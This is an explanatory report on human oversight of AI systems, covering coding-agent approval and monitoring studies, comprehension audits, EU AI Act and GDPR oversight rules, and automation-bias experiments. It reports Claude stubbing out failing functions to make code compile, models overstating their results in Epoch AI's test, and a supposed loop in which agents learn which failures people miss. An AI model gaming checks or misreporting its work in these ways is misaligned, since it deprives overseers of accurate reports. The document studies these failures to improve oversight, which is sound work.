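A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature. The agent may propose a plan, which the programmer can accept or change. The agent then reads files, edits code, runs a command, looks at the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until it considers the task done. Before some actions, such as running a command on the programmer's computer, it waits for the programmer's approval. The programmer can also interrupt at any time. The programmer then reviews the changes, usually in a "diff" that lists the lines added and removed, and accepts them or asks for more work.

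Coding agents do most of their work between the programmer's messages. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users typically sent about four prompts per session, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in GitHub Copilot, another coding agent. Their June 2026 sample contained 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls, or about 59 calls per session. The agent used a tool after nearly every call.

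In the Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Their knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered. Novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, while people with at least intermediate knowledge did so in 28% to 33%. But a model judged both the user's knowledge and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made the user look more knowledgeable. Anthropic also did not compare these sessions with Claude working alone.

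### Approving what an agent does

The programmer has to check the agent's actions as well as its code, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts asking permission for an action, and called the problem "approval fatigue". By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve.

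Most permission requests are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a model to decide whether an action may go ahead.

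| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated check. Blocking every command that either one flagged would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just six of the 116 commands the check missed. The share the testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

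The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. It did not report how often testers and the automated check blocked safe commands in the experiment. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding company Cursor, agree with Anthropic that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

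Programmers who read code carefully may still be careless about which actions they let an agent take. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of neither. The second difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

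The survey asked volunteers about their own habits, so its percentages may not hold for programmers in general. Its comparison of code review with permissions is more useful, because the same people answered both questions. Programmers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action, such as destructive commands, without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

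### Interrupting instead of approving

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (the work that follows one prompt) to about 9%. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

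Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when needed. That is plausible, but users who review each action before it runs can reject one without interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat when users stopped reviewing each action, even if they paid no more attention. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of these figures measures how many errors users missed.

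People correct agents much more often after seeing the result than while the agent is working. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to its response after about 46% of prompts. Late correction works well for code because a programmer can restore the earlier version, but it doesn't help if the agent has already sent a confidential file to someone else.

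In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of programmers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task and 51% when it changed more than they had asked, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. This fits the difference between how often programmers reject plans and how often they reject permission requests. Programmers know what they want and readily notice when an agent is building something else, but they are much worse at checking the individual commands it runs.

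### Reviewing 49,000 lines a day

Even a programmer who wants to read everything may not have time. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes an extreme case. Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, is the Anthropic employee who later encouraged Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. In May 2026 Sumner used an unreleased Claude model to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the translation took 11 days:

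535,496 / 11 ≈ 48,700 lines a day.

To read the code once in 11 days, a person working eight hours a day would have had to read about 100 lines a minute. If a careful reviewer manages 400 lines an hour, that reading would take about 1,340 hours, or 15 full-time reviewers working all 11 days. The real task was even larger, because the finished change added more than a million lines.

Sumner relied on several substitutes for reading:

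- **Written rules.** Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the rules down. Sumner read them and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448.
- **AI reviewers.** One instance of Claude wrote each change, and at least two others looked for reasons why it was wrong. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning. One found code that would have released a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, and then released it again. The compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had accepted it.
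- **The compiler.** It reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 instances of Claude divided among themselves.
- **Tests.** Bun already had tests containing about a million checks of its behaviour. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and eventually the tests passed on all six types of machine.

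Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching this process, reading samples of the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, when told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. One person could therefore correct a misunderstanding that affected thousands of changes without reading most of them.

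These substitutes leave gaps. A test detects only the kinds of failure somebody thought to test for, whereas a proof checker covers every step. The AI reviewers were the same model as the author, so they may have shared its blind spots. Rust also lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", which exempts them from some of the compiler's rules, and Sumner postponed reducing these sections until after the release. In July the programmer Simon Willison inspected a copy of Claude Code, which uses Bun, and found signs that the new version was already running on millions of devices. Wide use will expose some of the remaining faults, but only after they have affected users.

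Translation is also unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. With a new product, someone has to decide what counts as correct before anyone can write a test.

### Whether supervision saves time

Agents write code quickly, but people spend some of the time saved explaining tasks and checking results. Wu and colleagues recount a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest. METR's follow-up pointed towards a speedup, but the estimate was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment.

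The trial is still a reason not to judge productivity by how people feel. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of programmers said that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents both reported a reduced workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But users who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't, and counting changes doesn't measure their value or the work of repairing them later.

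### Mental load and the design of agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that current agents make their supervisors worse at supervising. They begin by noting that a programmer using an agent has to get the work done and also judge whether each step is safe, while remembering the plan, what the agent has already done and what might follow. This requires a lot of information, which arrives quickly and is spread over several places, and a permission prompt for one command shows little of it.

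Their second step applies Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who delegate to agents. Some direct evidence for this comes from programming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding and their ability to read and debug code, without making them much faster on average. Because the developers were learning something new, the experiments don't show that experts lose skills they already have.

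Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train models on it. A tired user may approve a confident summary without checking it. Training on that approval would teach the agent to write more confident summaries, which would make careless approval even more likely. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to miss. The researchers present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens.

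They propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them. Builders could ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, group related actions so that people can judge them together, and save approval requests for decisions that need human judgment. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate supervisors, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that whoever approves a result doesn't benefit from approving it. Planted errors would show whether supervisors were still paying attention, as in Anthropic's experiment, and a supervisor who missed one could be given a break or more training.

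These remedies have drawbacks. Extra questions could add to the fatigue they are meant to prevent, so they would work best alongside far fewer requests. Measuring how long people take over each approval is a form of workplace surveillance, and users may dislike tools that make them think harder. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both problems. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow as they happen. That is a good reason to doubt that approving each step will get easier, but people can also adapt by changing how they supervise, as experienced users of Claude Code seem to have done.

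How far agents' requests to people can safely fall depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which cases need a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with agents that audited hospital patients' records. Two agents were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify for a reliability target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%, which is 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 cases.

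### When the work is AI research

People and agents may reach transformative capability first in AI research, because each better model can help build the next. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The person doesn't have to understand the result. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

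People disagree about how much this has sped up research. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. Its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

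An October test by the research group Epoch AI gives reason for caution. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully succeed and already knew of the method.

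Both findings could be right, because Epoch AI tested whether models could invent one method without people, while the AI Futures Project estimated the pace of a lab where people and AI work together. Agents that write code and run experiments can speed up research even if people still supply the best ideas, but the work left to people then limits the gain, as in Amdahl's law. If both findings are right, AI research would be in what Kulveit and Hadshar call a cyborg period. Supervision would also matter more, because a researcher who relied on the models' own reports in Epoch AI's test would have judged their work too favourably.

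Outsiders can't see how carefully the companies review their code, but they can examine public projects. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI-related software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Meanwhile, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that reviewers write roughly as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code, though the estimate is imprecise because the figures are different kinds of average. Fewer comments per line don't necessarily mean that reviewers understand the code less, since automated tools may now catch the trivial mistakes that people used to point out.

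### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through comprehension audits. Independent experts would choose a piece of research or development, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The company would have to stop using work that nobody there could adequately explain.

The audit would cover the whole contribution, even if hundreds of agents had produced it. The people who directed the work and accepted the results would attend a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, called at short notice so that they had little time to study. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. Auditors would expect them to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how the team made its decisions, and to be familiar with the main findings and any anomalies. They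 would not have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already understands. No one would need to know everything, but at least one person would have to give an adequate answer on each important aspect.

A team could pass, pass on condition that it fixed a minor gap by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the company would pause development of the contribution and the release of every system that depended on it, including internal releases, until the team could show that it understood the work. Repeated or critical failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. The company could not discipline individuals for failing, because people who feared punishment would have more reason to hide what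 they didn't know.

Auditors would examine only a random sample. If a share f of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. If f is 5%, 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90. Audits can reveal that a company is losing its understanding, but they can't find most of the failures. Among 1,000 contributions of which 250 would fail, 17 audits would find about four.

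Unlike measures of productivity, the proposal gives a company a reason not to approve work faster than people can understand it, because doing so could delay a release. But a company that pays its auditors or controls their access could influence them, and competition could lead companies to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour outside audits required by law. They acknowledge that nobody has tried the audits. Some developers would prefer to automate research completely and let AI review it, but Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown such review to be adequate.

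A team could pass the audit without having caught the errors in its work. Sumner created the original Bun program and designed the process for translating it, so he might well pass an audit of the translation without having read most of the new code. Someone who understands a system can recognize a fault in it, but still has to look in the right place. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot that imposes no binding restrictions. The people running it could also plant errors in the agents' work and record whether teams that pass the audit catch more of them than teams that fail.

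## Officials who must review automated decisions

A programmer who accepts a faulty change can often undo it, but an official who approves a wrong refusal of benefits harms someone else, who may not know that a computer took part in the decision. Two EU laws deal with this problem. The AI Act regulates how companies and public bodies build and use risky AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals rights over automated decisions about them.

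### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

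Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples below are for a hypothetical system that recommends whether to grant a welfare benefit.

| Clause | The reviewer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it handles irregular incomes badly |
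| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a recommended refusal may be wrong |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a risk score of 70 means |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Grant the benefit anyway |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt a batch of refusals after finding a fault |

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, even though a false match could do particular harm in their work. Adding a second person also does not guarantee that errors will be caught. Skitka found no benefit from adding a second crew member in the flight simulator, though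 those pairs worked together and Article 14 requires separate checks.

Clauses (a) to (c) concern the reviewer's knowledge, and (d) and (e) give the reviewer power. None sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) states that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when a reviewer understands a system well enough.

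These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for enforcing the Act. It also weakens a separate training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", and now they have to take measures to support its development.

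### The duty concerning automation bias

Clause 4(b) names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this makes Article 14 the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. They found almost nothing in the Act's drafting history to explain why legislators chose this bias and left out others, such as the tendency to distrust algorithms. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study lost more accuracy by overrating their own judgment than by trusting the AI too much or too little, and a warning about automation bias could make that overconfidence worse.

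Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the duty falls on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead, or at least on both. The provider has to make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where managers decide how many cases a clerk handles and what happens to clerks who disagree with the system. Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence but does not mention automation bias.

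The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would normally have to know what the right decision was, and often nobody does. A provider could display a warning on every screen and argue that this was enough. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be responsible for the result. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself instead of requiring only awareness of it.

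### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises, or the person has explicitly consented to. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

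The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole, because an organisation that puts a person at the end of the process can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated. It therefore has a reason to employ a reviewer even if that reviewer never changes a decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed the loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and how it had produced the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender, which had not calculated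 it, could not.

A human signature at the last step is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22. But the court did not specify how much reliance counts as strong. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores, which made strong reliance easy to establish. Strong reliance would be harder to establish for an official who departs from the score in one case out of ten.

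The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation presume that the system is deciding by itself and supervise it accordingly. One of its examples is a risk assessment tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

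### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined what help a person could get. Clerks could change it, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

Clerks who rarely override a program may still be doing their job, because a very accurate program needs few corrections. But a low override rate limits how many errors they can have corrected. If clerks override a share o of all cases and the program is wrong in a share e, they cannot have corrected more than o/e of its errors. If they override 1% of cases, they can have corrected at most one error in five when the program is wrong in 5% of cases, but could have corrected every error when it is wrong in 0.5%. Nobody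 can say exactly what e is for the Polish program, partly because who deserves which kind of help is a political question.

The reasons for the low rate are better evidence that the check was nominal. According to the EDPS, clerks had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The way the program presented its results made it hard to tell whether they suited the person concerned. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

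Most of these problems are not automation bias. A clerk who knows that the category is wrong but whose manager forbids changing it is not trusting the machine too much. The kind of warning clause 4(b) encourages would not have helped that clerk. The power to override in clause 4(d) would have helped, but only if the job centre had let clerks use it.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green argues that such failures are to be expected. Governments want to use algorithms but worry about errors and unfairness, so they require a person to review the results. Green first claims that people generally can't do what these rules assume. They struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and some of their overrides introduce new errors or biases.

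Green's second claim is that the rules do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use. Officials and voters who might otherwise reject an algorithm accept it because a person is in charge, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

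The second claim has some support. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. A patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval did not make it more accurate. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group was involved, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

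One reply to Green is that review has purposes besides catching errors. People affected by a decision may want to explain their circumstances to someone who can respond, and the GDPR protects their ability to do so in some cases. In-Mind criticises the AI Act for concentrating on risk and neglecting transparency and people's ability to contest decisions. A hearing can also improve the decision, because the applicant may provide facts the system lacked. An official who learns that an applicant missed appointments because of an operation can improve on the algorithm's decision without being better at analysing the same data.

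This is a good reason to keep a right of appeal, but not to have an official approve every case without meeting the person. It also applies only if the official can change the outcome. Otherwise, the hearing gives people the false impression that they can contest the decision, which is the kind of reassurance Green warns about.

The other reply is that organisations can design review better. Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people can never do the job. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people who had reached the right answer themselves rejected 80% of the AI's wrong advice. But an ordinary government office may not match the good results found in some arrangements, so Green's proposal to demand evidence before adoption makes sense even if better design is possible.

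### Teachers and wrong grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether professionals correct an obvious error less often when they think an AI made it. In their experiment in Greece, 1,339 teachers each saw one piece of student work and a grade of 5 out of 10. The work's five answers were already marked right or wrong, so the fair grade was easy to work out. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

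The 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh for half the teachers, who saw four right answers and should have given an 8, and too lenient for the rest, who saw only one right answer and should have given a 2. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI. They measured the gap between each teacher's grade and the fair one, which was 3 for a teacher who left the 5 unchanged.

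| | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| Grade too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 |

The AI label made a difference only when the grade was too harsh. After the researchers adjusted for teachers' characteristics and location, the remaining unfairness was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger under the AI label than under the colleague label. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. With lenient grades, the difference could easily be due to chance.

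The label was the smaller part of the problem. Even when teachers believed that a colleague had given the harsh grade, they left nearly half of the original error uncorrected on average. With lenient grades, they left almost two thirds under either label. People seem to correct only part of an error, whoever made it. Human review would have the same weakness if another official made the first decision.

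Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. Their statistical analysis attributes about 73% of the effect to teachers' views of the grader's ability. However, they asked for these views only after teachers had chosen a grade, so the answers may partly justify that choice. They also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

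The AI label had a clear effect on harsh grades among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, and an effect close to zero among older and less confident teachers. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so they are a weak basis for choosing reviewers, but they give a reason to doubt that familiarity with technology makes someone better at checking it.

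Each teacher graded one exercise in a survey, with no student waiting for the result. In a school, teachers might take more care, but they would have less time and would seldom have a list of which answers were right. The supposed AI and the supposed colleague gave identical grades, so the experiment tested the effect of the label and can't show whether teachers would do better or worse with a real grading system than without one.

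### Warnings about the AI's errors

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, researcher Rigissa Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they also need to learn how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such warnings in three experiments.

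Participants played doctors who had to diagnose an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An AI recommended a diagnosis for the first 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 split between the two colours. The researchers then switched the AI off, and participants classified 25 more samples, including five with that split.

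The first experiment, with 175 students, used a warning that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The second and third, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of errors on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| | AI on, no warning | AI on, warning | AI off, no warning | AI off, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
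| Experiment 1 | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| Experiment 2 | about 30% | 17% | about 28% | about 14% |
| Experiment 3 | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

The warnings reduced copied errors in the first two experiments. In the third, the difference while the AI was on could easily be due to chance. That experiment also had a group who never received recommendations, and they made errors on only 4% of these samples in the first phase. People with the AI made about eight times as many errors, even after a warning.

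Many participants kept repeating the AI's mistake after the AI was turned off. Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people against this, because the unwarned group did clearly worse than the group without AI, while the warned group no longer did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not clearly differ, so the evidence for protection is weaker than it first appears.

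In the first experiment, some students instead read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information. They made errors on 20% of the samples, a rate between those of the other two groups. The difference from either group could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that one wording works better than the other.

The third experiment raises a more serious problem for clause 4(b). More than 80% of the people who used the AI reported noticing that it made errors. They estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%, but still copied about a third of its mistakes. The participants were not doctors and no patient was at risk, but the task was easy enough that people without AI rarely got these samples wrong. A provider could satisfy a duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias without making them much better at catching errors.

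### What the EDPS recommends

The EDPS builds on Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective check, which it lists as the means to intervene, relevant information, agency and fitting intentions. Most of its advice is about how to meet these conditions. It says employers should give reviewers stable jobs, enough time for each case and training that includes examples of the system failing. Reviewers should be able to override a recommendation without fearing for their careers. Where there is time, they can record their own decision before seeing the system's. The EDPS also suggests having a second person check important decisions, either after the first reviewer or independently at the same time.

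The condition about intentions may be the hardest to meet, because reviewers usually share their employer's aims. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records with welfare claims and sent people debt notices. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but they were rewarded for meeting targets for the number issued, and many processed them without proper review. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

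Like Green, the EDPS wants public evaluation and approval before an organisation starts using such systems. It also argues that governments should ban systems that violate fundamental rights, because reviewers cannot fix them case by case.

### Measuring whether review works

A regulator can't learn much from a reviewer's approval of a decision, or even from how often reviewers disagree with the system. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Nobody can tell whether 95% is too high without knowing how often the recommendations were wrong.

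Planted errors solve this problem because the auditor knows the right answer. Airport security already uses them through Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage at unpredictable times, then tells the screener whether they spotted the weapon. According to the EDPS, this measures screeners' performance, keeps them attentive and gives them practice.

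A benefits office could do the same with invented applicants. Auditors would add some files with clearly wrong recommendations, for example because the system ignored a document proving low income. They would also add some with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The files would look like ordinary cases, and the auditors would remove them before the office paid or refused anything.

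Suppose reviewers override 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and 4 of 100 right ones. If the office handles 10,000 real cases a year and the system is wrong in 5% of them, reviewers would correct about 300 of the 500 errors but overturn about 380 of the 9,500 right recommendations. Review would make the office slightly less accurate. It would still be worthwhile if an uncorrected error did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a wrong override, which is plausible if the error leaves someone without money for rent and the override costs the state a small payment.

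Planting more files gives a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If they catch 6 out of 10, it could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. A small office might need to plant files for a year or combine its results with those of similar offices.

Auditors would have to make the planted errors as hard to spot as real ones, or the results would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. They could base the planted errors on mistakes found through appeals. They could also have independent experts re-examine a random sample of real decisions without seeing the system's recommendation, which might reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant. Sampling can measure how well a check works but can't replace it because, as the EDPS points out, sampling finds errors only after they have affected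 people and misses those outside the sample.

The results would also help a regulator find the cause of a failure. If reviewers miss most planted errors at the end of a shift but few at the start, they probably need fewer cases. If they notice the errors in an interview but don't override them at work, the problem is more likely to be their managers. Auditors should follow each override to the final decision, because a supervisor may reverse it.

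Planted files can't measure judgment where reasonable officials disagree about the right answer, or show whether real applicants get a fair hearing. To check for a fair hearing, a regulator could track how many people contest a decision, how long they wait, whether the official considers their new evidence, and how often the outcome changes. It could also have trained testers apply under invented identities, explain why the system's recommendation is wrong, and record whether anyone with the power to change it listens.

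## Delegation, military targeting and responsibility

When a human-AI team causes harm, the person may have neglected to check the machine, or may never have had a realistic chance to. Calling both cases "human error" blames some people unfairly and makes the next failure harder to prevent. Researchers distinguish responsibility diffusion from two other problems, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone.

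### Diffusion, gaps and crumple zones

Suppose targeting software mistakes an ambulance for a military truck, two analysts approve the strike, and the crew die. If each analyst checked less carefully because the other analyst and the software were also involved, diffusion of responsibility contributed to the deaths. Researchers can measure this diffusion by comparing how often people check when working alone and when sharing the task.

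The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them controls it. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and Matthias argued that nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame. For example, a strike could kill an ambulance crew even though the analysts checked diligently and the developers tested the software properly.

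One objection is that whoever chose to use an unpredictable system can be held responsible for that choice, even if they could not foresee the particular mistake. This is convincing if the commander knew that nobody had tested the software on ambulances, but weaker if a well-tested system fails in a way nobody had reason to expect.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator who was nearest to an accident but had little control over it can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

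A remedy for one of these problems can cause another. Naming a single reviewer should reduce diffusion of responsibility, because that reviewer can't assume that somebody else will check. But if the reviewer can neither see nor change what the machine does, naming them only determines in advance who will be blamed for its mistakes.

### Cheating through a machine

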